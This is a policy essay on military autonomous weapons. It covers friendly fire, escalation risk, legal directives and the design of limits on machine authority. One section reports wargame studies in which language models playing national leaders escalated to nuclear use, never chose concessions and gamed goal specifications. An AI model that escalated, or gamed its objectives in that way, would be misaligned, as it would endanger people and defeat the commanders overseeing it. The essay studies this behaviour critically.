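Scharre compared what would happen if weapons that could all use the same seeker to find enemy radars began mistaking friendly radars for enemy ones. The HARM missile, which a pilot fires at a known or likely radar, flies for about four and a half minutes and has little chance of finding a wrong target. The Harpy searches for over two and a half hours, so it has more chance of finding one, but it can destroy only one target. A hypothetical autonomous drone with several missiles could search for 8 to 24 hours and keep attacking until it ran out. The seeker's error would be the same in each case, but the drone would do more harm because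 it has authority to attack more targets over a longer period.

Identical systems can also fail in the same way at the same time. If ten of the batteries in the example have the same fault and meet the same conditions, they make 200 wrong engagements in five minutes instead of 20. Scharre argued that differences between people protect an army against this, because thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake at once.

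A shared fault can be more dangerous than independent errors, even if it causes no more mistakes on average. Suppose ten crews each have an independent 1 per cent chance of attacking a friendly aircraft on a given night, while ten automated batteries share a fault that makes all of them do so on 1 per cent of nights. Both groups average 0.1 mistakes a night. But the chance of at least five mistakes on the same night is about 1 in 40 million for the crews and 1 in 100 for the automated batteries.

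The 2003 record gives limited support to this fear. The coalition deployed about 60 Patriot units without a mass failure, perhaps because few aircraft descended towards a battery with a silent IFF. The Army had also trained its Patriot crews to trust the software, so they were less independent of it than assumed in the calculation.

### Errors of speed and errors of scope

One way to separate the effects of speed and scope is to ask whether the same people, with the same information, would have avoided the mistake if they had had more time. If so, speed contributed to it. If not, the machine was working in a situation its designers or commanders had not prepared it for, which is a problem of scope.

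Haste contributed to the Tornado shootdown, because the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the Patriot crew had waited. But the criteria also covered missiles that Iraq was not known to have, and the return route did not account for the likely reach of the Patriot batteries. Commanders could have narrowed the criteria or moved the route without slowing the crew's response to a real Iraqi missile.

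ARI has proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with exceptions for urgent defences. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. Extra time is of little use to a crew that has no wider picture of the airspace and has been told to trust its screen.

Clearer limits on when the launchers could fire would have prevented the F/A-18 mistake, because the director's order to get ready would have been harmless if firing had required a separate order. Reacting faster would not have helped.

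Scope can also grow when a battery moves to a place with unfamiliar allies or aircraft, even if nobody changes its software. The software may wrongly classify an ally's jet or an airliner as an enemy. A human crew new to the area may make the same mistake, but it can ask a local controller if it has time and a working radio.

### People also shoot their own side

Human judgment causes friendly fire too. On the day the Tornado was lost, an American A-10 attack aircraft fired on US Marines at An Nasiriyah. Investigators blamed poor communications and a changing battle plan, and concluded that the pilots had acted appropriately on what they knew, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004). Two days later, a British tank fired on another near Basra, killing two soldiers and wounding two, according to the UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee.

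In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a mistake he made in August 2009, when his platoon of US Army Rangers was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers.

Ramos thinks that software that combined the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still opposes letting a machine make the decision in close ground combat, where it would have to judge people's intentions. His case strongly supports machine advice but is weaker evidence against machine decisions, because the human judgment he defends failed that day.

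He also accepts that autonomous weapons may work in places with little clutter, such as the open ocean or structured airspace. The Patriot losses are a reason for caution about airspace. Ramos describes the sky as structured and predictable, but Hawley describes the airspace Patriot defends as cluttered and ambiguous.

Software could identify friendly aircraft better than a crew can by checking each track more quickly against flight plans, transponders and other radars. An army can get much of this benefit by giving software the authority to block a shot but not to start one. If crews wrongly chose to fire on 2 of every 1,000 friendly aircraft, and the software blocked 70 per cent of those shots, the number fired on would fall to 0.6 per 1,000. But the software would sometimes block a shot at a real missile, so crews would need a way to override it.

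### What comparison would settle it?

A fair comparison would test human approval and automatic fire against the same attacks, with the same friendly traffic. It would count both friendly aircraft hit and enemy missiles missed, because counting only friendly fire would favour a battery that never shoots.

Combat records cannot show whether wider machine authority causes more friendly fire, because commanders probably switch to automatic when an attack is heaviest. Any extra mistakes could then come from the mode or from the conditions. Calculating an error rate also requires a count of the friendly aircraft that each battery tracked and correctly left alone, which inquiries may not collect because they usually start from the accident.

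Friendly fire is also too rare to measure easily. Suppose human approval produces one wrong shot in 20,000 friendly flights, close to Patriot's rate in 2003, and a machine halves that. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement with a standard statistical test, an army would need about 940,000 flights under each arrangement, or about 23 times as many as in the 2003 invasion.

Simulators can supply that many flights, and test ranges can add some real ones. But a simulator would have caught the F/A-18 failure only if someone had thought to include the radar interference. Armed forces may have useful secret test results, and the Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified. No public comparison of this kind appears to exist, so nobody outside government can say with confidence whether firing automatically causes more friendly fire than requiring human approval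 for the same task.

### Air-defence losses since 2024

The US Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024 and nearly hit a second. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, a volley of Houthi drones and missiles had strained the crew and its equipment, and some of the causes were systemic.

A larger loss came in the 2026 war with Iran, when three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March. Iran was firing missiles and drones at several Gulf states at the time. NDTV's *From Aircraft To Lives* quotes US Central Command's description of the loss as "an apparent friendly fire incident". All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident. In June, CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* still described the loss as Kuwaiti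 friendly fire.

These accounts do not establish whether automation had any part in the Kuwait losses, so the case is not evidence that a machine had too much authority. Crews under pressure, a faulty identification system or an automatic mode could each produce the same result. The case does fit the concern about scope, since one country's defenders were handling another country's aircraft.

Central Command is also investigating whether friendly fire brought down an F-16 that crashed into the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December, according to Political Wire's *U.S. Military Is Investigating Friendly Fire in F-16 Downing* (2026), which relays The New York Times. The Jerusalem Post reported that rescuers recovered the pilot in good condition near the coast of Oman. The findings may take a long time to come out, since Britain published its summary of the Tornado inquiry 14 months after the crash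 and Central Command took more than 20 months to release its report on the F/A-18.

### Gallego's questions

Senator Gallego began his June letter about Directive 3000.09 with a question about friendly fire, the first of six (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). He asked how the new directive would protect American troops from autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and the target recommendations of AI software. The recommendations matter because a wrong one can lead to friendly fire even when a person approves the attack.

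Gallego also asked how the Pentagon would stop an enemy from tricking a system into hitting friendly forces or civilians. He asked whether it had assessed the possibility that an enemy might do this to make an ally close its bases or airspace to American forces, and whether allies had been briefed about autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory. Such briefings could help allies plan safe routes, which the Tornado's crew lacked.

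Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. Until the Pentagon publishes the revised directive, outsiders cannot check which of these protections it contains.

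## Does wider machine authority weaken control of escalation?

A machine that fires on another country can start a war or widen one. Escalation is inadvertent when actions widen a conflict and leaders did not intend that result. Human commanders have also caused inadvertent escalation, so the case against wider machine authority depends on whether machines make it more likely or harder to stop.

### How leaders keep a crisis from growing

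In October 1962 President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. He chose a naval blockade over an air strike, so his forces did not have to begin by killing anyone. He announced the blockade before it took effect, so Moscow knew what he objected to and which ships he would stop. The delay also gave Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, time to turn his ships around and offer a deal.

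Kennedy also paused when his own plan called for an attack. His advisers had agreed that if the Soviets shot down an American reconnaissance plane over Cuba, American aircraft would destroy the missile site responsible. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba fired without asking Moscow, shooting down a U-2 and killing its pilot. Kennedy did not order the strike, and he and Khrushchev reached a settlement the next day.

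A computer with standing authority to carry out the agreed plan would have struck the site. The plan had seemed reasonable when the advisers made it, but by 27 October Kennedy thought an attack might lead to nuclear war. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) points out that crisis bargaining often requires leaders to see the dispute as the opponent does, or to slow events down until calmer people prevail.

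### Machines that answer each other

Automatic systems may react to one another before any leader knows that a clash has begun. Suppose two hostile fleets are close together, and a fault on one ship launches two missiles at the other fleet. Each fleet's software fires back, and its missiles arrive, within a minute. The admirals need five minutes to understand what is happening and switch the software off.

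| What each fleet's software may do | Missiles fired at ships in five minutes |
|---|---|
| Shoot down incoming missiles | 2 |
| Also fire back the same number | 10 |
| Also fire back twice the number | 62 |

The software is equally fast in all three rows. The exchange continues only if both fleets let their software fire back. If one fleet allows only interception, the shooting ends after the other fleet's first reply.

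CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that analysts worry about "flash wars", which would start and grow at machine speed. A RAND study for the US Air Force concluded that several interacting forms of automation carry very significant risks, especially for stable deterrence. These are expert judgements, and no known war has started this way.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The term "flash war" comes from a stock-market accident. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell almost 1,000 points, to about 9 per cent below the previous day's close. More than half of the fall happened within a few minutes. Prices then rebounded almost as quickly, and the index ended the day about 3 per cent down.

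Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, explained the crash in a joint report that September. An investment company had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on an index of 500 companies. Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the company's program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

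At 2.45 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the exchange halted trading in the contracts for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, and prices began to recover. That evening, exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, some as low as a cent a share.

The selling program followed its instructions, which set no limit on price. Similarly, two fleets' software could follow its orders exactly and still cause a battle that neither admiral wanted.

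Fighting is harder to stop than trading. The exchange could halt everyone because all the traders used its system and accepted its rules, but two states at war have no shared authority that can halt both. An admiral can build a pause into his own software, but the enemy may keep firing during it, and a sinking, unlike a trade, cannot be reversed afterwards.

The analogy also exaggerates the speed of a naval battle. Trading programs can exchange thousands of contracts in seconds, while missiles take time to reach their targets and ships run out of them. The analogy fits cyberattacks and radio jamming better, since neither involves waiting for a weapon to arrive.

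### A permitted target with political consequences

A machine can also cause a crisis by attacking a target its orders allow. Suppose a commander authorises drones to destroy any mobile missile launcher in a coastal area of China. China's DF-26 missile can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and a drone's camera probably cannot tell which one is fitted. If the drones destroyed ten launchers, the commander might report a success while Beijing feared that an attack on its nuclear forces had begun.

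People also choose attacks that risk escalation. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a radar station at Armavir, in southern Russia, that is part of Russia's early-warning system for nuclear attack. The Washington Post reported that American officials worried Russia might think someone was trying to blind it. The Ukrainians could weigh that risk before they attacked. A drone searching for "any enemy radar" would avoid such a station only if someone had excluded it.

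The political meaning of a target can change during a mission too. If two governments open secret peace talks on the second day of a three-day drone operation, an enemy headquarters that was a useful target on the first day may now contain the negotiators. The commander may not know about the talks, and even if he does, jamming may prevent him from recalling the drones.

### Doubt about whether anyone gave the order

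In a crisis, each government tries to work out what the other intended. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States apologised and explained that the planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply office but had mistaken its location. Chinese officials did not accept the explanation, and crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China.

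If an autonomous weapon had dropped those bombs, Beijing would have had more explanations to consider. An American leader might have ordered the strike, a commander might have set the weapon's permissions too loosely, the software might have failed, or a third party might have deceived it. A government that attacked deliberately could also blame the software, so Beijing could not have relied on that explanation to tell an accident from an attack.

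Lawyers use the term "putative self-defence" for cases in which a state uses force because it honestly but wrongly believes it is under attack. Amoroso and colleagues note that the legal debate about it mostly concerns cyberattacks. They find a mistaken AI warning of a nuclear launch more troubling because of the catastrophe that could follow.

### A wargame with autonomous weapons

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, RAND, 2020) describes the clearest experiment on delegation itself, a wargame of a conventional conflict in which both sides had AI and autonomous systems. Players could change how much the systems did without approval. The speed of the systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game.

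Players also used the autonomy settings to signal resolve. By setting a weapon to fire by itself, they warned the opponent that crossing a line would have consequences, whatever the leaders felt at the time. Such a signal is stronger because the leaders have given up control. Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, cites a survey experiment by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), which similarly found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them.

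RAND researchers also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially those meant to de-escalate. If a captain turns a ship away to show a wish to end a confrontation, for example, software that tracks only speed and position might classify the turn as preparation for an attack.

The researchers called their report exploratory, and its wargame findings come from a single game. One game can reveal a path to escalation that planners had overlooked, but not how often it would happen. This game also couldn't show whether the same players would have escalated with crewed ships.

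### Language models as national leaders

Later experiments replaced the human players with AI. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five language models, with one model running all eight invented countries in each simulation. Over 14 simulated days, the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. Each simulation began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack.

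All five models showed some escalation, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) emphasises that arms races developed even from a neutral start. Escalation was often sudden and hard to predict, and in rare cases ended in nuclear use. The models are now several generations old, so the study better shows how the concern arose than how current systems behave.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to full nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement.

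At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon (one aimed at a military target) in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. After nuclear threats or attacks, opponents reduced their level of force only 25 per cent of the time. Full nuclear war was much rarer, occurring in three games.

Payne also built unclear intent into the game. Each action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming a more severe one. The side that suffered the accident knew about it, but its opponent saw only the result. In two of the three full nuclear wars, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action, and an accident escalated it to full nuclear war.

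Small risks add up in a long crisis. If each nuclear-level action has a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident, and the two sides take 20 such actions in total, the chance of at least one accident is about 88 per cent.

Time pressure also appeared to increase escalation. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the two effects.

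### Why the models escalated

The rules of Payne's game gave the players reasons to escalate. The side that chose the more severe action generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. In one scenario, players were told that the side to strike first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. Launching nuclear weapons under those instructions may simply be a good strategy for the game.

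*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports a small test that supports this explanation. League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear-weapons laboratory, had AI players lead two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The players set their own aims and described their moves freely. The countries carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, and they avoided it again after one country received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson instead told that country to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

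As League and Dawson describe it, that instruction specified a result but did not limit the means of achieving it. The outcome resembles specification gaming. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and could not tell whether the goals or the free choice of moves explained the difference from Payne's results.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) blames the training data instead. Much of the published writing on nuclear strategy is about threats and resolve, and to deter adversaries, governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Leaders' private doubts rarely appear in the texts models learn from. Both explanations could be right.

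*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested single decisions instead of whole games. Eight models answered each question five times. The questions were based on 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. Most of these answers were threats. Gemini used the weapons most often, but in only 1.9 per cent of its answers.

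Some of the gap between that figure and Payne's 95 per cent arises because the first is a rate per decision and the second a rate per game. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision had a 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 45 per cent of games would include at least one use. The rest must come from other differences, such as the models, the scenarios and the rewards for escalation. The calculation assumes that each decision is independent, which is unlikely in a crisis where one attack leads to another.

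Jensen and colleagues found that a model's five answers to the same escalation question all agreed only 43 per cent of the time. This makes a model's advice hard to test. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in a fifth of its answers, there is about a one in three chance that it will not do so in any of five tests. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

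### What simulated players can show

None of the 2026 experiments included human players, so they don't show that people would have done better. The best-known direct comparison, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), gave 107 national security experts and several language models the same fictional US-China crisis near Taiwan. Partway through, an American AI weapon on automatic fire killed Chinese personnel by mistake, and the players had to recommend a response. The experts and the models agreed on many choices, but the models could be more aggressive and changed their answers when the researchers changed the scenario.

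That game had no nuclear options, and neither the experts nor the models faced real consequences. Panda and Reddie argue that games played only by language models provide data about the models but very little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. League and Dawson accept that, but they expect people to make future decisions together with AI, so the models' behaviour is worth studying in its own right.

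The experiments are most relevant to AI that advises commanders or plans campaigns. A model that tends to recommend threats could influence a general even if the general makes every decision. The experiments provide little evidence about a ship's gun that follows fixed rules, or about drones choosing targets, because the models played presidents. No government has proposed giving a language model the authority that the models had in Payne's experiments.

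### Lost drones and first strikes

Supporters of autonomy can argue that machines might reduce the risk of escalation because losing them may provoke less retaliation. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last minute. He said he had been told that about 150 people would die, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) similarly found that military officers in wargames retaliated less after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft.

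This is good evidence about losing a drone, but much weaker evidence about a drone that kills someone, since the victims' government has little reason to care whether a pilot was on board. A remotely controlled drone also keeps its pilot out of danger, so the benefit does not depend on machine authority. An enemy may shoot at a drone because he expects a mild response, and the RAND game suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones.

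A faster defence could also reduce the pressure to strike first. Suppose a leader receives a warning of an attack that may be false. Attacking first would bring his country 40 units of harm, while waiting would bring 100 if the warning is true and none if it is false. He can expect less harm from attacking if he thinks the chance of a real attack is above 40 per cent. If automatic defences cut the harm from a real attack to 50, that threshold rises to 80 per cent, so he can wait for better information in more cases.

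This argument is strongest for interceptors that protect the country's own forces. But a leader who expects his defences to stop most of the enemy's missiles may also feel safer starting a war. The opposing country may then fear a first strike and prepare its own weapons to launch more quickly.

Another reply is that speed is the wrong thing to worry about. The Belgrade bombing did not happen at machine speed, and a drone could destroy a nuclear-capable launcher after searching for two days. In the two-fleet example, the number of missiles varied from 2 to 62 while the reaction time stayed the same. This counts against broad authority, because it would give both fast and slow machines more ways to cause a crisis.

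Speed still matters once machines can fire back. If each reply took ten minutes instead of one, the admirals in the example could stop the exchange after the first salvo.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In their November 2024 Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons, Presidents Biden and Xi also called for prudent and responsible development of military AI. According to Jensen and colleagues, all nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have made some form of commitment to human control.

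The statement includes no means of verification and covers only the final decision. A president could comply by making that decision personally, even if an AI system had ranked the possible responses or wrongly reported an attack. The statement also does not cover conventional weapons, so a drone that destroyed a nuclear-capable launcher without human approval would not breach it.

After President Trump met Xi in September 2026, the US government announced on 25 September a channel for AI incidents and regular talks on advanced AI. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the next exchange was due by November. The channel could reduce doubt about who ordered an attack, because one government could quickly tell the other that a weapon had malfunctioned and offer evidence.

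A crisis hotline will help only if the other side answers and believes the message. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Even a successful call takes minutes to arrange, and in that time two automated fleets could fire dozens of missiles. Kennedy and Khrushchev had a similar problem in 1962, when their messages took hours to arrive, and their governments set up a direct link the following year.

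## Can machine authority be broad enough to compete and still be limited?

If a crisis hotline is too slow to stop two automated fleets, any restraints on the machines have to be in place before the first shot. Many people who want military AI to react quickly accept this. They take a middle position, in which a machine acts at full speed but only within limits that a person has set in advance.

Armed forces publish little about how such limits perform in battle, so most claims about their drawbacks, or about how an enemy would exploit them, rest on reasoning rather than measurement.

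### Six limits and their costs

An expiry time ends the machine's authority at a fixed moment unless a person renews it. This protects against forgotten settings, like the automatic mode that the Patriot tactical director overlooked in 2003. But renewal gives the crew an extra task during an attack, and if they miss it, the ship falls back on slower manual approval. An enemy who notices that automatic fire pauses every 15 minutes can send a second wave during a pause, so crews would be safer renewing early and at irregular intervals.

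A geographic limit keeps the machine's mistakes away from places such as an airliner route or a neutral country's waters, but it also reduces the range at which the machine can respond. If a ship's software may fire only within 20 kilometres, an enemy drone circling at 25 kilometres can guide missiles to the ship until a person approves a shot at it. A weapon must also know its own position to stay inside the limit. If an enemy falsifies satellite signals, the weapon can use its own motion sensors, but these become less accurate over a long flight.

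A list of permitted target types rules out attacking anything else, including new threats. In June 2025 Ukraine hid attack drones in lorries, drove them deep into Russia and launched them at air bases. A defending system permitted to target only missile launchers could not have attacked those lorries, and adding lorries to its list would have endangered every driver in the area.

A cap on engagements limits the damage a fault can do, but an enemy can exhaust a cap of 40 by sending 40 cheap decoys before the real attack. If a crew is present, the software can request more shots after 30, while there is still time for someone to approve them. A drone out of radio contact cannot make that request.

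Authority can also shrink in stages when a drone loses its link. For example, a drone with a working link might attack any launcher of a listed type. After ten minutes without a link, it might attack only launchers that a person has already picked out, and after an hour it would fly home. This prevents a drone from acting for days on an order that its commander would have cancelled. But it gives enemies a reason to jam the link, because a powerful transmitter can take away most of the drones' authority without shooting any of them down.

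Finally, an automatic stop halts the machine when something looks wrong, such as when two sensors disagree or the rate of fire is unexpectedly high. It can interrupt a fault that would otherwise repeat until the ammunition ran out. But a very large attack also looks unusual, and if the system pauses for five seconds so that a person can check, a missile flying at 300 metres a second comes 1.5 kilometres closer. An enemy who learns what triggers the stop may also set it off, perhaps by copying a friendly aircraft's signal.

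### The stop-or-ask clause

The Pentagon already requires such limits. Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (2023), an autonomous weapon that cannot stay within its commander's limits must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before it continues. A drone ordered to destroy a launcher by 06:00 must therefore break off or radio for permission if it arrives at 06:05.

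The clause sets no numerical limits. The limit is whatever the commander intends, so a commander who intends his drones to search a whole province for three days can comply with it. A drone without a radio link cannot request instructions, so it can comply only by stopping.

Ship defences against saturation attacks are exempt from the directive's senior review, but they must still stop or ask for human input. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, so this requirement does not bind an AI agent that defends a military network.

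Another provision guards against the gradual widening of authority. If the Pentagon substantially changes an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, senior officials must review it again before development and before fielding. The provision may miss changes to orders, though, so a commander who extends a search from one valley to three may still be within what the officials approved. Nobody outside the government knows whether either provision will survive the rewrite that President Trump ordered.

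### Weapons control status for machines

Will Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, wants commanders to control machines with the air-defence orders they already use. In an opinion piece carried by Blaze Media, he argued that a system attacking warships in the Taiwan Strait during a declared conflict should operate under "free" or "tight" orders, while the same system in central Tehran should be under "hold", which would require a person to authorise each engagement. Military doctrine would allow the loosest settings only where enemies are easy to tell from everyone else.

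The proposal is attractive mainly because it makes clear who is responsible. Thibeau calls a status "a decision with a name and an owner", unlike a threshold buried in software. He adds that the country already trusts the same commanders to set these statuses for human crews.

Human crews, however, can hold fire under "free" if something seems odd, while a machine does so only if someone has programmed what counts as odd. Thibeau also assumes little civilian traffic in the strait, which is one of the world's busiest shipping routes in peacetime. The PLA has practised moving troops on civilian ferries, so a ship's shape would not always show whether it was a lawful target.

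The three statuses set how sure a system must be before it fires. A commander would still need separate limits on how long it may continue, how far it may go and how many missiles it may use. In a city, "hold" also depends on a working link to the person who authorises each attack.

### A carrier group under drone attack

Suppose 120 jet-powered drones fly at 150 metres a second towards an aircraft carrier and its escorts. Radar finds them 20 kilometres away, and the admiral wants to destroy them before they come within 2 kilometres. If we ignore the interceptors' flight time, the ships have 120 seconds to do so.

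If each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of hitting, firing once at every drone and again at the 36 expected to survive takes 156 shots. An operator who needs ten seconds for each approval can approve 12 shots in the time available, so the group would need 13 operators working without a pause. Software could fire all 156 in time, but about 11 drones would still come within range of the ships' guns.

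The admiral therefore has a strong case for a very high tempo, but the attack gives him no reason to grant long persistence or wide scope. His order might set these limits:

| Limit | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 15 minutes, unless an officer renews it | Each wave lasts only minutes |
| Area | 20 km around the ships, except a corridor for returning aircraft | Most friendly traffic stays outside it |
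| Targets | Drones and missiles heading for a ship | Radar can measure speed, size and course |
| Number | 200 shots, with a request for more at 160 | The plan needs 156 |
| Lost link between ships | Each ship defends only itself | No ship fires on another's outdated radar picture |
| Automatic stop | No shot at anything that returns a friendly code | Returning pilots may miss the corridor |

Renewals would take little time. In a three-hour attack, 12 renewals of 15 seconds each would take an officer three minutes. Friendly fire would still be possible under the order, because an aircraft with a faulty transponder could stray out of the corridor.

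### Three days without contact

Now suppose the admiral wants to stop the attacks at their source. He sends drones ashore to hunt mobile launchers for three days through heavy jamming, so nobody can approve, renew or cancel anything. The drones now need authority because they are cut off from their operators, not because they must act quickly. Every limit on that authority has to rely on what each drone can measure by itself.

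Mistakes also accumulate over time. Suppose the area holds 10 launchers, and 4,000 different lorries drive through it each day. The software recognises 90 per cent of the launchers and mistakes one lorry in 1,000 for a launcher. If the drones see every vehicle, they attack 9 launchers and 4 lorries on the first day. Over the next two days, they attack 8 more lorries but, unless new launchers arrive, at most one more launcher. Authority that expired after one day instead of three would allow nearly all of the attacks on launchers but only a third of the attacks on lorries.

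The admiral could also narrow the targets by letting the drones attack only vehicles they have just seen launch a missile. Lorries would be almost safe, but every launcher could fire at the fleet once before the drones could attack it. He might also exclude launchers that can carry nuclear warheads, such as those for China's DF-26, but those could keep firing.

The admiral must also decide what the drones should do when they receive no signal. If they need a regular "continue" signal to keep operating, the enemy can stop them by jamming it. If they continue until they receive a "stop" signal, jamming can keep them from learning of a ceasefire. The drones could instead leave the jammed area every six hours to check for orders. If each trip took one of those six hours, they would lose a sixth of their search time but never act alone for more than five hours. That loss seems acceptable for most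 hunts, so three days without contact is partly the admiral's choice.

### Who checks the limits

A cap or an automatic stop can be trusted only if someone tests it before use and monitors it afterwards. The Government Accountability Office's October review gives some reason for doubt. The office surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about the department's 2021 guidelines for responsible AI. According to KJZZ, four officials said their requirements were not aligned with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Six had identified risks in using their projects in operations.

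Ten answers are too few to represent 300 projects, and most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the guidelines. The evidence of a staff shortage is firmer, as the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten posts by February. The Pentagon agreed to address the shortage but had not done so by 22 October.

Hegseth also ordered cuts at the Pentagon's operational test office starting in May 2025, reducing its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Staffing has since partly recovered.

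Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, has proposed putting limits into law. His *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* would require the Pentagon to identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force that involves an autonomous weapon or AI. For five years, a commander or operator would also have to verify every target with information that does not come only from AI. The bill would exempt missile defences and other systems that intercept weapons used against American forces.

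That exemption would probably cover the carrier group's order, but it would not cover the three-day hunt, and nobody could verify a launcher that an isolated drone had just found. Beyer's bill would also make the Pentagon report how much the rules had prevented or delayed the use of force, which would supply some of the missing evidence about the military disadvantages of limits.

The Senate Armed Services Committee wrote broader rules into its annual defence bill. Autonomous systems would have to allow human supervision and intervention, include fail-safes for manual control and record how they select targets, according to the Arms Control Association. The operational test office would check that the systems work as expected against enemies who adapt, but the administration has asked to cut the office's budget by two-thirds. The bill would also create a repository of failures and near misses,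 which researchers could use to learn how often limits work.

None of this has become law. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate's defence bill on 14 July, and that the House passed its own, less specific bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July. The Democrats objected to the Senate bill's cost and to the war with Iran. After Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still described the bill's future as uncertain.

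International talks are moving more slowly. On 21 November the parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A month earlier, 163 states had backed a call to negotiate an instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a treaty.

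### Do limits survive a war?

Sceptics expect commanders to loosen limits as soon as they start losing. For example, the United States agreed in the London Naval Treaty of 1930 that submarines must not sink merchant ships before taking their crews to safety. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. More recently, Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because they feared a Russian attack.

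There are signs of the same pressure now. In a September memo, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone weapons and required a signed explanation for every refused request, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. But the memo speeds up approval of the equipment without changing the rules for using it.

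Defenders of limits reply that armies have often kept them. European powers held large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War and hardly used them in battle. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had adopted them, and no army has openly adopted them since. The Pentagon kept the core of Directive 3000.09 when it reissued the directive in 2023, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

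The directive is the weakest of these examples. It has not yet faced a major war against an enemy of equal strength, and the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the directive's review, as DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) pointed out. Neither side appears to have a systematic count of how often limits on weapons hold, so both rely on selected cases.

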